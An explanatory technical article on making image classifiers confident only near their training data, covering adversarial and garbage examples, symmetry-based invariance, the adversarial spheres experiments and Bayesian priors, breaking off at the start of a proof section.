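# Using known symmetries to make classifiers confident only near their training data

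## Confidence, adversarial examples and symmetry

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and assigns a probability to each label on a fixed list, such as "cat", "dog" and "horse". Engineers train it by adjusting a large set of numbers, called weights, until it reproduces the labels of a collection of training examples. This determines its output on those examples but leaves its output on other pictures largely unconstrained. Many classifiers assign almost all the probability to one label even when a picture resembles nothing in the training set.

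One possible remedy is to build in a symmetry the engineer knows before collecting any data, such as the fact that the mirror image of a cat is a cat. A classifier with this rule has fewer ways to fit the training examples, and so perhaps fewer ways to be wrongly certain elsewhere. In two dimensions, a few lines of algebra show what the rule changes. Its effect is harder to work out for real images, which have thousands of dimensions.

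### From score to confidence

The last layer of a classifier produces a real number z_i, called the logit, for each class i. The softmax is the standard way to convert logits to probabilities (Penso, 2025, *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*). It gives class i the probability exp(z_i) divided by the sum of exp(z_j) over all classes j. The classifier predicts the class with the largest probability, and its confidence is that probability. With two classes, a single logit z is enough, and the probability of the first class is σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A logit of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a logit of 5 gives 99.3%, and a logit of 50 gives a probability about 2 × 10^(−22) below 1.

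These numbers look like probabilities, but they need not match real frequencies. A calibrated classifier is right on nine in ten of the inputs where its confidence is 0.9, but Penso notes that neural networks are often overconfident. This is a problem in a hospital that sends only low-confidence scans to a physician, because the physician won't see the scans that the classifier gets wrong with high confidence.

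The usual fix, temperature scaling, divides every logit by one constant chosen on held-out data. This helps on familiar inputs, but *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) points out that inputs far from the training data can still get high confidence afterwards. For example, halving a logit of 50 still leaves the confidence within about 10^(−11) of certainty.

### Adversarial and garbage examples

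An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that the classifier misclassifies it. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, adds that humans still recognise the altered picture as its original class. In the best-known case, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), a network labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence, then "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence after a tiny change to the pixels.

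The paper's explanation needs only a linear score, w·x, where x is the list of pixel values and w the list of weights. Shifting each of n pixels by a small amount ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, raises the score by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. With 10,000 pixels, ε = 0.01 and m = 0.1, the score rises by 10. That is enough to move a two-class logit from −5 to +5, which takes the classifier from 99.3% confidence in one class to 99.3% confidence in the other. The paper argues that deep networks are close enough to linear for the same method to work. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, it made one network misclassify 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

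A garbage example starts from no valid picture at all. It resembles no training example, and the classifier is confident about it anyway. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* calls these "rubbish class" examples and finds them easy to make. Fed 10,000 images of pure random noise, a digit classifier gave more than 50% probability to some digit in 98.35% of cases, and its average confidence in those cases was 92.8%. A plain linear classifier did the same on 59.8% of the images. Linear scores grow with distance: double the input and, apart from any constant term, the logit doubles. (There is a related proof for networks of ReLU units, a very common type.)

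Training the classifier on some garbage worked only in part. The retrained network made no errors on random noise but still failed on noise altered by one small adversarial step. Gal and Smith (2018), in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, give the general reason that nobody can train on every point outside the training set. Their definition of "adversarial" includes garbage, but the distinction is still useful because adversarial examples involve small changes to an input, while garbage lies far from the training data.

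### Doubt from missing data and doubt from noisy labels

A good classifier would have low confidence on garbage inputs. A confidence of one half can have two different causes. The first is label noise, or aleatoric uncertainty. For example, some handwritten digits could be either a 1 or a 7, and more examples will not settle which. The second is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from having too little data near the input. *JUCAL* (2026) describes it as the part of the uncertainty expected to shrink as data accumulate. The boundary between the two depends on the model. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss, which is random for most purposes but partly predictable for someone who knows the coin's exact physical state.

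A single set of weights produces a single probability, which cannot separate label noise from uncertainty about which weights are right. A Bayesian neural network (BNN) can separate them by comparing the predictions of many weight settings. It starts from a prior, a probability distribution over weights chosen before any data arrive, and averages the predictions according to each setting's prior probability and fit to the data. If two equally good settings both assign a class 50% probability for a new input, the uncertainty is label noise. If one assigns 100% and the other 0%, the average is still 50%, but the uncertainty is about the weights, and learning the label would eliminate one of the settings.

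Gal and Smith measure this disagreement by mutual information, which is the entropy (a measure of unpredictability) of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the separate predictions. It is zero bits when both settings give 50%, and one bit when one gives 100% and the other gives 0%.

### Symmetries and orbits

A symmetry of a classification task is a set of transformations of the input that leave the true label unchanged, as mirroring a photograph of a cat does. Mathematicians require the transformations to form a group, meaning that undoing any of them, or applying any two in succession, is also a transformation in the set. *Group-invariant Coresets for Data-efficient Active Learning* (Ayres, Bermudez and colleagues, 2026) states the condition on labels as p(y | x) = p(y | g·x) for every transformation g.

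Whether the condition holds depends on the task, and it is easy to misjudge. Otto, Zolman and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Framework to Enforce, Discover, and Promote Symmetry in Machine Learning*, give the example of handwriting, where rotation turns a 6 into a 9 and reflection turns b into d. A slightly rotated 6 is still a 6, but small rotations add up to large ones, so they do not form a group, and digit classification does not have exact rotation symmetry.

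The orbit of an input is the set of everything the transformations can turn it into. For an aerial photograph of a car under rotation, the orbit is that photograph at every angle. A function f is invariant if it gives the same output on the whole orbit, so f(g·x) = f(x) for every transformation g. A detector that reports whether the photograph contains a car should be invariant. A function is equivariant if its output changes in a fixed, known way when the input is transformed. A program that draws an outline around the car should be equivariant, so that when the photograph turns by 30 degrees, the outline does too.

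The distance up to symmetry from an input x to a training example is the smallest distance from x to any transformed copy of that example. For example, rotating the photograph of the car by a quarter turn produces an image that is far from the original when compared pixel by pixel, but its distance up to rotation is zero.

For transformations that preserve lengths, such as rotations and reflections, *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) proves that this minimum is a proper distance between orbits. *Bi-Lipschitz Quotient embedding for Euclidean Group actions on Data* (2024) proves the same for closed groups of Euclidean motions. The minimum is not a proper distance for changes of brightness, because dimming shrinks every picture towards black and so brings any two orbits arbitrarily close together. One way to avoid this, used by Ayres and colleagues, is to pick a standard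 representative of each orbit and compare the representatives.

### Why "near the training data" must mean near its orbits

A classifier can easily avoid being confidently wrong if it outputs "don't know" for everything except close copies of its training examples. But it would be nearly useless because it would have low coverage, which is Gal and Smith's term for the share of valid inputs that a model classifies with confidence.

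Radial basis function (RBF) networks show this trade-off. Each unit responds only near one stored point, and *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* found that such a network made no errors on random noise. But the units are not invariant to any significant transformation, so they generalise poorly.

Invariance changes which inputs count as close to the training data. Suppose a task's labels do not change under rotation about the origin, and one training point is at (1, 0). The point (0, 1) is about 1.4 away in a straight line but 0 away up to rotation, so a classifier that measures distance to orbits can accept it. The point (0, 10) is 9 away even up to rotation, so the classifier should still output "don't know". Gal and Smith therefore ask for both invariance to every transformation that preserves the labels and uncertainty that rises away from the training set enlarged by those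 transformations. They illustrate this with the task of telling two concentric spheres apart, because the orbit of one training point on each sphere covers that whole sphere.

Rotating a photograph of one cat never produces a photograph of a different cat, so a practical classifier must also accept images within some distance of each orbit, the set of images that the symmetry produces from one training image. The symmetry does not determine that distance.

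### Ways to build a symmetry in

Weight tying builds the symmetry into the architecture. A convolutional network applies the same small filter at every position of the image, so when the picture shifts, the filter's responses shift with it. Otto and colleagues describe how this idea extends to rotations and reflections, and show that for a large class of models a symmetry amounts to linear constraints on what the model can learn. The symmetry is then exact, and *Transversal Pooling Neural Networks* (2026) adds that the smaller search space can reduce the training data required.

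Averaging runs an unmodified model on every transformed copy of the input and averages the outputs. This makes any model exactly invariant if the group is finite. For a continuous group, such as all rotations, one usually averages over a sample of the transformations. *Enforcing Symmetries on Pre-trained ML Models for Physics* (2026) shows that averaging cannot increase the expected squared error if the target function and the distribution of inputs both have the symmetry. This result covers average error on ordinary inputs and does not guarantee anything about inputs unlike the training data.

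Data augmentation adds transformed copies of the training examples, with their labels, to the training set. Ayres and colleagues describe it as training on a loss averaged over each orbit. It is easy to do but usually gives only approximate symmetry. *The High Cost of Data Augmentation for Learning Equivariant Models* (2026) studies a linear least-squares problem and finds that, with randomly drawn transformations, the remaining asymmetry falls roughly as the inverse square root of the number of draws, so reducing it tenfold takes about a hundred times as many draws. A well-chosen set of transformations gives exact invariance in the same problem.

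One can also build the symmetry into the prior of a BNN, or into a kernel, a function that specifies how strongly the outputs at two inputs are correlated. If the kernel treats all members of an orbit alike, observing the label of one picture reduces the uncertainty at every transformed copy of it. Gal and Smith require this of their idealised BNN. The drawback is that the standard construction averages over the whole group. *Data Augmentation* (2026) looks for ways to get the same statistical performance by using only part of the group.

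### What invariance does to a linear score

A linear score w·x + b is invariant to a transformation that acts on x as a matrix g if w·(gx) = w·x for every x. The left side equals (gᵀw)·x, where gᵀ is the transpose of g, so the condition is gᵀw = w. If g preserves lengths, gᵀ is its inverse and the condition becomes gw = w. A linear score is thus invariant to a set of such transformations exactly when each of them leaves w unchanged. *Neural Networks for Learning Counterfactual G-Invariances from Single Environments* (2021) proves this equivalence for finite groups.

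Averaging a linear score over the group produces such a vector. Elesedy and Zaidi (2021), in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models*, show that this averaging replaces w by Pw, where P is the average of all the matrices g. Applying one more transformation only reorders the terms of the average, so gPw = Pw. P leaves any vector that was already fixed unchanged. P is also symmetric, because the group contains the inverse of each of its members. P is therefore the orthogonal projection onto the subspace of fixed vectors, and Pw is the invariant weight vector closest to w.

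The number of dimensions this removes from weight space varies widely with the group. Elesedy and Zaidi give two extremes in d dimensions. Invariance to reflecting one coordinate removes one dimension, while invariance to every reordering of the coordinates removes all but one. Rotations of the plane about the origin leave only the zero vector fixed, so a rotation-invariant linear score in the plane is constant.

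The smallest example has two training points, (1, 0) with label A and (−1, 0) with label B. Suppose a classifier's logit for A is w·x, with weights w = (5, 5). The two points get logits 5 and −5, so it classifies both correctly with 99.3% confidence. The second coordinate is zero at both points, so any second weight would fit equally well. At (0, 10), which is equally far from both training points, the logit is 50 and the classifier gives A a probability of almost 1. With weights (5, −5), which fit the data just as well, it would give B that probability instead.

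Suppose the engineer knows that labels do not change when the second coordinate flips sign. The group has two members, the identity and the flip, and their average P keeps the first coordinate and sets the second to zero. The weights become (5, 0), the logit at (0, 10) becomes 0, and the confidence drops to one half. Augmentation would have changed nothing here, because flipping (1, 0) gives back (1, 0).

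One can also average the probabilities instead of the logits, and the choice matters:

| Input | Probability of A, weights (5, 5) | After averaging logits | After averaging probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 99.3% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| (0, 10) | almost 100% | 50% | 50% |
| (1, −10) | almost 0% | 99.3% | 50% |
| (10, 0) | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

The last row shows the limit of the method. The point (10, 0) is 9 away from the nearest training point, even counting flipped copies, and its logit is still 50. The flip does not change the first coordinate, so it removes no false confidence in that direction. In the third row, averaging logits leaves 99.3% confidence at a point 10 away from the nearest training example, because the score no longer depends on the second coordinate.

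The drop to one half at (0, 10) also depends on the score being linear. Invariance under the flip requires (0, 10) and (0, −10) to have equal logits. In a linear score without a constant term, those logits are also negatives of each other, so both must be zero. A curved score can be invariant without being zero there. For example, 5x₁ + 5x₂² is invariant under the flip and fits both training points exactly as before, but its logit at (0, 10) is 500.

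## A controlled experiment: telling two concentric spheres apart

The two-point example can be solved by hand, but it has only two dimensions and a linear score. *Adversarial Spheres* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) introduces a task with 500 dimensions and a curved boundary, for which the correct classifier is still easy to write down. Half the inputs lie on a sphere of radius 1 and half on a sphere of radius 1.3, both centered at the origin, and each sphere is one class. The label depends only on a point's distance from the origin, called its norm, so rotating the point about the origin doesn't change its label.

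In this task, the data manifold, the lower-dimensional surface on which real inputs lie, is the two spheres. Every point on them is a valid input with a definite label and no label noise, so a classifier's only uncertainty should be epistemic. The boundary with the most room on either side is a sphere of radius 1.15. Photographs don't allow such a clean test, because nobody has an exact description of their manifold, and people may disagree about whether a cat picture with altered pixels still shows a cat.

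### Straight-line distance in 500 dimensions

Two random directions in 500 dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. Two random points on the inner sphere are therefore about √2 ≈ 1.41 apart by Pythagoras, two points on the outer sphere are about 1.84 apart, and a point on one sphere is about 1.64 from a point on the other.

Because of these distances, a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training point mislabels new points on the outer sphere. They are closer to the training points on the inner sphere (1.64) than to those on their own (1.84). More data barely helps. Even with 25 million training points on the inner sphere, a new inner point would typically be about 1.2 away from the nearest one, although its distance up to rotation is still zero.

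### An accurate network with errors nearby

For this task, Gilmer and colleagues trained an ordinary ReLU network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. They trained it for a million steps, using 50 fresh random points at each step, or 50 million in total. The network then made no errors on 10 million new points from each sphere.

Next they searched for errors with an attack that stays on the sphere. The attack starts at a correctly classified point, takes a small step in the direction that most increases the probability of the wrong class, rescales the result to its original norm, and repeats. Any point it finds is a valid input with a known label, and was as likely to be in the test set as any other. The errors it found were on average 0.18 away from the random starting points, about an eighth of the distance between two random points on the inner sphere.

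Some of the errors were large. Gilmer and colleagues looked at the plane containing two of the worst directions they had found. The network misclassified the entire circle where that plane cuts the outer sphere. It also confidently assigned some points with a norm above 2 to the inner sphere.

The attack found errors on the data manifold itself, so they cannot all be explained by what had been a popular account of adversarial examples, that they lie off the manifold, where the classifier has had no training. The network also placed its boundary badly between the spheres. From a point on the inner sphere, the nearest point in the gap that it labelled "outer" was on average 0.08 away, about half the distance to the ideal boundary.

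The problem depends on dimension. In two dimensions, the same network trained on 100 points made no errors on either circle. Gilmer and colleagues could train it so that the attack found no errors in up to about 60 dimensions, but not in more. They also prove that on a high-dimensional sphere, even a small error rate means that most points are close to an error.

ReLU networks have particular difficulty classifying points by their norm. Without constant terms, such a network satisfies f(tx) = t·f(x) for every positive t, so its logit has the same sign at x and at 1.3x. If it labels a point on the inner sphere correctly, it must mislabel the point in the same direction on the outer sphere. Constant terms make the task possible, but a trained network can still tend to give both points the same label. In a similar experiment, *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep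 learning* (2019) moved each training point straight out or in to the other sphere, and the trained network misclassified all of the moved points, even with 65,536 training examples. The effect disappeared when the outer sphere had radius 2.

Bachmann, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Hofmann (2021), in *Uniform Convergence, Adversarial Spheres and a Simple Remedy*, attribute this to an architecture that relies more on a point's direction than on its norm. In their analysis of infinitely wide networks, either a large enough constant term in the last layer or enough data removes the problem. They therefore doubt that the problem is very relevant to more realistic datasets, where direction carries information about the label.

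### A network with an ellipsoid for a boundary

The boundary of a ReLU network is too complicated to write down, so Gilmer and colleagues also trained a simpler network, which they call the quadratic network. It has one hidden layer of 1,000 units, and each unit squares a weighted sum of the coordinates. The network adds up the squares, multiplies the total by a number w and adds a constant b. With W for the 1,000 × 500 matrix of hidden weights, the logit for the outer class is

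w·xᵀWᵀWx + b.

The matrix WᵀW is symmetric, so one can rotate the coordinate axes until it has no cross terms. If z₁, …, z₅₀₀ are the coordinates of x along the new axes and s₁, …, s₅₀₀ are the singular values of W (the factors by which it stretches each axis), the logit becomes

w(s₁²z₁² + … + s₅₀₀²z₅₀₀²) + b.

The boundary is where the logit equals zero. Moving b to the other side and dividing by −b gives

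α₁z₁² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² = 1, where αᵢ = −w·sᵢ²/b.

When the coefficients are positive, this is an ellipsoid centred on the origin that crosses axis i at a distance of 1/√αᵢ. To separate the spheres, it must cross every axis between 1 and 1.3, so each coefficient must lie between 1/1.69 ≈ 0.592 and 1. If a coefficient is above 1, the ellipsoid cuts inside the inner sphere along that axis, and the network labels the inner points there "outer". If a coefficient is below 0.592, the ellipsoid bulges through the outer sphere, and the network labels some outer points "inner". One can therefore tell exactly whether errors exist by checking the 500 coefficients, without running an attack.

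When the quadratic network trained on fresh points at every step, as the ReLU network had, all 500 coefficients ended up in the right range. Gilmer and colleagues then trained it on a fixed set of one million points. It again made no errors on 10 million random points from each sphere, but most of its coefficients were wrong. The paper's text gives 325 wrong coefficients and an estimated error rate of about 10^(−20), while a figure caption and an earlier version of the text give 394 and about 10^(−11).

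Gilmer and colleagues started one network with all its coefficients in the right range, where it gave the outer class a probability of 0.0016 on the inner sphere and 0.9994 on the outer. After 1,000 further training steps, it still developed adversarial examples. Training minimises an average loss that depends on the probability of the correct label, and this loss is above zero even when every label is right. The network can therefore lower the average by becoming more confident at typical points while its worst points cross the boundary.

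### How 500 wrong coefficients can give right answers

Suppose that 250 of the coefficients are 0.5 and the other 250 are 1.09, so that all 500 are outside the permitted range. At a typical point on the inner sphere, each group of coordinates accounts for about half the squared norm, so the sum that the network compares with 1 is about 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.09 = 0.795, and the network classifies the point as inner. At a typical point on the outer sphere, the sum is 1.69 times as large, about 1.34, and the network classifies the point as outer. Both classifications are correct because the coefficients that are too low offset those that are too high.

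The appendix of *Adversarial Spheres* shows how to estimate the error rate. One can generate a random point on the inner sphere by drawing 500 independent numbers uᵢ from a standard normal distribution and dividing them all by the length of the resulting vector. The network misclassifies the point if the sum of αᵢzᵢ² exceeds 1, which is the same as

(α₁ − 1)u₁² + … + (α₅₀₀ − 1)u₅₀₀² > 0.

Each uᵢ² has mean 1 and variance 2. The left side therefore has mean m = Σ(αᵢ − 1) and variance s² = 2Σ(αᵢ − 1)². The central limit theorem says that a sum of many independent terms is roughly normal, so the error rate is about 1 − Φ(−m/s), where Φ(v) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below v. (The version in the main text of the paper lacks a square root and a minus sign.)

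In the example, m = 250 × (−0.5) + 250 × 0.09 = −102.5 and s² = 2 × (250 × 0.25 + 250 × 0.0081) ≈ 129, so s ≈ 11.4. An error requires the sum to be about nine standard deviations above its mean, which has probability of about 10^(−19). The same calculation for the outer sphere gives nearly the same error rate.

Gilmer and colleagues warn that they don't know how accurate the approximation is so far out in the tail. In this example it is much too pessimistic. The Chernoff bound, an exact inequality, shows that the error rate on the inner sphere is at most [(1 − 0.18t)(1 + t)]^(−125) for any t between 0 and 5.5. At t = 2.28 this is about 2 × 10^(−36), which is too rare for any random test to find.

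Yet almost every point is fairly close to an error. Starting from a typical inner point, an attacker can shrink the 250 coordinates with coefficient 0.5 and stretch the others to keep the norm at 1. Once the shrunken coordinates account for less than about 15% of the squared norm, the sum exceeds 1 and the network classifies the point as outer. This takes a rotation of 22 degrees, or a straight-line distance of 0.38.

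A network can be accurate even if its output doesn't depend on half of the directions in the space. In 2,000 dimensions, a quadratic network with 1,000 hidden units can respond to at most 1,000 independent directions, and its coefficient along each of the others is zero. Gilmer and colleagues trained such a network and estimated its error rates at 10^(−21) on the inner sphere and 10^(−9) on the outer. With more dimensions, a network can be wrong about individual directions in more ways and still classify nearly every random point correctly.

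### What rotation invariance leaves to learn

The most general quadratic score is xᵀAx + b, where A is a symmetric 500 × 500 matrix. A has 500 diagonal entries and 124,750 distinct off-diagonal entries, so training has to determine 125,250 numbers plus the constant b.

Rotation invariance reduces the 125,250 quadratic coefficients to one. A quarter turn in the plane of coordinates i and j replaces xᵢ by −xⱼ and xⱼ by xᵢ, so it exchanges xᵢ² with xⱼ² and reverses the sign of xᵢxⱼ. The score can stay the same for every x only if the two squares have equal coefficients and the product has coefficient zero. Since this holds for every pair of coordinates, the score must be a‖x‖² + b, where ‖x‖ is the norm of x and a is a single number. More generally, any function of one vector that is invariant under all rotations and reflections depends only on the vector's norm, a classical theorem given in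 *Scalars are universal* (Villar, Hogg and colleagues, 2021).

Two training points are enough because the model has only a and b to learn. If the score is negative at one inner point and positive at one outer point, then a + b < 0 and 1.69a + b > 0. The boundary is then a sphere with a radius between 1 and 1.3, so it classifies every point on both spheres correctly. The unconstrained quadratic network was trained on a million points and still got most of its coefficients wrong.

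Averaging an existing network over all rotations can also correct its errors. This replaces the 500 coefficients with their mean. In the example above, the mean is 0.795, so the boundary becomes a sphere of radius 1.12 and the network makes no errors on the two spheres. Averaging should also fix the networks that Gilmer and colleagues trained on a million points. The mean coefficient is roughly the value of the network's sum at a typical inner point, so a network that classifies nearly all random points correctly has a mean in the permitted range, even if most of its coefficients are outside it.

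Zack Davis, who writes about AI alignment, has remarked that a person would not need a million data points to notice that every norm is either 1 or 1.3. But a person who computes the norms has already found the one quantity that matters, while the networks are given 500 separate coordinates and no hint to combine them that way.

A model can also get the radius without having the rotations specified in advance. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) builds features from the distances between data points. Two random points on a sphere of radius r are almost always about r√2 apart, so these distances reveal the radius. The paper argues that a classifier using such a feature makes almost no errors, even under attack, after training on a modest amount of data. Rotating the whole dataset leaves the distances between points unchanged, so this feature doesn't depend on the choice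 of axes either.

### Averaging over many ellipsoids

Bekasov and Murray (2018), in *Bayesian Adversarial Spheres*, used the same task to test whether a Bayesian method would at least become uncertain at the adversarial points. Many ellipsoids fit a limited training set, and their predictions should differ where one of them misclassifies a point.

The model is logistic regression on squared features. It computes a weighted sum of x₁², …, x₅₀₀² and converts the result to a probability with the function σ. It also needs a constant term, which the paper's formula omits, but subtracting the average from each feature has the same effect. The boundary can be any ellipsoid whose axes line up with the coordinate axes. The model has 500 weights, compared with 125,250 for a general quadratic score, so the choice of features already rules out most of the wrong boundaries that a general quadratic could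 learn.

Bekasov and Murray trained the classifier on 1,000 points and gave each weight an independent normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 100. They chose a broad prior because the labels have no noise, so the correct classifier is certain on both spheres, which requires large weights.

They compared several ways to use this prior:

- The maximum a posteriori (MAP) method keeps only the single most probable weight setting.
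- Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) draws weight settings from the posterior, which is the distribution over weights after taking account of the data, and averages their predictions.
- The Laplace approximation replaces the posterior with a normal distribution that matches its curvature at the most probable setting.
- Variational inference also fits a normal distribution to the posterior, but adjusts it as a whole.
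- A bootstrap ensemble averages many models, each trained on a different random resample of the data.

The attack again searched only the sphere, looking for the point where the averaged prediction gave the highest probability to the wrong class. Averaged predictions are hard to attack because σ is almost flat where a model is nearly certain, so the search has little slope to follow. Bekasov and Murray therefore began each search on a related quantity with a usable slope and switched to the real objective after 300 steps.

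### A prior in which the weights share a mean

With an independent prior, learning that one weight is about 50 tells the model nothing directly about the next. But the right boundary is a sphere, so the right weights are all equal. Bekasov and Murray built this in with a prior in which every weight has the same unknown mean μ:

wᵢ = μ + eᵢ, where μ has variance σ_μ² and each deviation eᵢ has variance σ_w².

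The variables μ, e₁, …, e₅₀₀ are independent with mean zero. The variance of each weight is then σ_μ² + σ_w². For two different weights, the deviations contribute nothing to the covariance, which leaves σ_μ². The correlation between any two weights is therefore

ρ = σ_μ² / (σ_μ² + σ_w²).

If σ_μ is zero, the correlation is zero and the prior is the independent one. The correlation rises to one half when σ_μ equals σ_w, and to 0.99 when σ_μ is ten times σ_w. At a correlation of 1, all the weights would be equal and the model would be exactly rotation invariant. The shared mean is thus a soft version of the symmetry, which makes nearly spherical boundaries more probable but still allows others. Bekasov and Murray do not give their value of σ_μ, so the strength of the correlation in their experiment is unknown.

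The effect on predictions is easier to see in the weighted sums themselves. Ignoring the constant term and any rescaling of the features, the prior covariance between the sums at two points x and x′ is

σ_w²·Σxᵢ²x′ᵢ² + σ_μ²·‖x‖²‖x′‖².

The first term is large only when x and x′ are large in the same coordinates, while the second depends only on their norms. Take x to be a typical training point on the inner sphere and x′ to be the point at distance 1 along the first axis, where an ellipsoid with a bad first coefficient makes its worst error. With independent weights, the correlation between the two sums is about 0.03, so a training label gives almost no information about the sum at x′. With σ_μ = σ_w, the correlation is about 0.71, so each training label reduces the uncertainty on the whole sphere, including in directions with no training points nearby.

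### What the attack found

Bekasov and Murray report the following results. The first column of numbers is the average probability of the correct class on ordinary test points. The second is the highest probability of the wrong class that the attack could find. For the last column, they trained or sampled a second ensemble in the same way and evaluated it at the points the attack had found against the original ensemble.

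| Method | Correct class, average | Wrong class, worst point found | Wrong class, same points, second ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAP | 1.000 | 0.999 | – |
| Bootstrap | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.957 |
| Laplace | 0.501 | 0.499 | – |
| Variational | 0.991 | 0.606 | 0.516 |
| MCMC, independent weights | 0.976 | 0.558 | 0.205 |
| MCMC, shared mean | 1.000 | 0.341 | 0.301 |

The MAP model had the same problem as Gilmer and colleagues' networks. Its error rate on random points was below 10^(−5), but it misclassified some points on the spheres with 99.9% confidence. It became immune to the attack when the training set was large.

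Averaging over the posterior removes most of this false confidence. With MCMC and independent weights, the highest probability given to the wrong class falls to 0.558, close to an even split between the two classes. But confidence on ordinary points also falls slightly, from 1.000 to 0.976. Bekasov and Murray explain that some of those points are far from the training data, so it is reasonable for a model that doesn't use the symmetry to be less certain about them.

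Other ways of producing uncertainty did worse than MCMC. The bootstrap models made the same mistakes, and a second ensemble gave almost the same wrong answers at the same points. The Laplace approximation avoided confident errors by giving both classes about 50% everywhere, so it had essentially no coverage. Its normal distribution was far too wide because the posterior is nearly flat around its peak, where many steep boundaries fit the data equally well. The variational method came close to MCMC, although it left out the largest weights, which are nearest the truth.

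With the shared mean, the average probability of the correct class returns to 1.000. The highest probability of the wrong class that the attack found is 0.341, so it found no point on either sphere that the model misclassified. As expected from the symmetry, the model is more certain about valid inputs, and its worst error on them is smaller.

The last column makes the second half of that result less secure. At the points found by the attack, the second ensemble's probability for the wrong class was 0.205 with independent weights and 0.301 with the shared mean, so the shared mean did worse on this measure. The drop from 0.558 to 0.205 suggests that much of the attack's success against independent weights came from chance features of one sample of 1,000 weight settings. An attack on a finite sample exploits such features, so it tends to overstate the worst case for the full posterior. A second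 sample tends to understate it, because the attack did not search for that sample's own worst points. If the attack did find the worst points for the first sample, the true value is probably between 0.205 and 0.558 for independent weights and between 0.301 and 0.341 for the shared mean. These ranges overlap, so the experiment does not settle whether the shared mean would improve the worst case for an exact Bayesian average. This uncertainty does not affect the gain in confidence on ordinary points.

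The choice of prior also limits what one can conclude. Bekasov and Murray say that the data favour the shared mean, but that they tried it because of what they knew about the problem. They knew that the boundary was a sphere, which has equal weights in these features. Nobody has such a short description of what distinguishes cats from dogs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly points out that real images do not lie uniformly on a sphere.

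The success of MCMC also does not carry over automatically to image classifiers. In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) note that Bekasov and Murray tested only simplified synthetic data. In their tests on standard image datasets, fairly simple attacks broke every BNN they tried, including some trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method many researchers regard as the gold standard.

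### Confidence at large norms

The attack stayed on the two spheres, so the table has no results for garbage examples. A short calculation shows that the shared-mean model must be confident about many of them.

Start with the fully symmetric case, where all the weights equal μ and the boundary has radius 1.15. The logit for the outer class is μ(‖x‖² − 1.3225). If the model is 99.3% confident at norm 1.3, the logit there is 5, which makes μ about 13.6. The rest follows:

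| Norm | Distance to the nearest sphere | Logit | Preferred class | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −18 | inner | 99.999998% |
| 1.3 | 0 | 5 | outer | 99.3% |
| 2 | 0.7 | 36 | outer | almost 100% |
| 10 | 8.7 | 1,342 | outer | almost 100% |

The point with norm 10 is at least 8.7 away from every training example, even after any rotation, but the model is far more confident about it than about a real point on the outer sphere. The model is also very confident at the origin, which is not on either sphere.

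Averaging over the posterior does not help here. For any one weight setting, the logit along a fixed direction from the origin is a constant plus a coefficient times the squared norm. If the weight setting classifies both spheres correctly in that direction, the logit is negative at norm 1 and positive at norm 1.3, so the coefficient must be positive. As the norm grows, the logit then rises without limit and the probability of the outer class tends to 1. A Bayesian average can stay below certainty at large norms only if some of its weight settings have a negative coefficient in that direction, and those settings misclassify at least one of the spheres there.

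Independent weights allow some disagreement of this kind. If a third of the sampled settings had a negative weight on the first coordinate, the averaged probability of the outer class along the first axis would level off at two thirds. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020) describes a similar limit for Bayesian ReLU networks. As the input grows, the average logit and the spread of the logits grow at the same rate, so the confidence approaches a constant below 1. The same argument applies to squared features, where the average and the spread both grow with the square of the input's norm.

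The shared mean reduces this disagreement by pulling all the weights towards a common positive value. In the limit of exact symmetry, every weight setting that fits the training data gives the outer class a probability that approaches 1 as a point moves outward in any direction. The symmetry that removes the errors on the spheres can therefore make the model more confident about points far outside them. Rotations never change a point's norm, so the uncertainty that Gal and Smith ask for away from the spheres has to come from a separate assumption.

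## A proof for idealised classifiers

Gal and Smith prove that a classifier has no adversarial examples if it meets two conditions, one of which is this separate assumption. The invariance condition requires the classifier to be invariant to every transformation that leaves the labels unchanged. The uncertainty condition requires it to be uncertain about every input outside small balls around the training points and their orbits. They first published the result only for BNNs, as *Idealised Bayesian Neural Networks Cannot Have Adversarial Examples* (2018), and later extended it to other models.

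### Definitions

The proof covers two-class classifiers. The model outputs p(x), the probability that input x belongs to class 1, which changes continuously with x. Gal and Smith choose a small threshold ε, such as 0.1. The model is confident of class 1 where p(x) is above 1 − ε and confident of class 0 where p(x) is below ε. Anything in between counts as "don't know".

Their definition of an adversarial example covers garbage examples as well as altered inputs. An altered input x + η counts as adversarial if η is small and the model confidently predicts different classes for x and x + η.

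Gal and Smith assume that no training input has both labels. For the proof, they add every transformed copy of every training point to the training set, giving each copy the label of its original. In the task with two concentric spheres, the copies of one training point on each sphere cover both spheres. The network never trains on the enlarged set, but if it is invariant and fits the original points, it fits all the copies too.

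An idealised network outputs exactly the label, 0 or 1, at every point of the enlarged set. A real network can only come close, because σ reaches 0 or 1 only at an infinite logit. A Bayesian average of idealised networks also outputs exactly the label at these points, because every network in the average does.

The measure of uncertainty is mutual information, I, which is high when the networks in the average disagree. Let H(p) be the entropy of a prediction with probability p. It is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and falls to 0.47 bits at p = 0.1 or 0.9. The uncertainty condition is that I is greater than H(ε) everywhere outside the balls.

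### The proof in three steps

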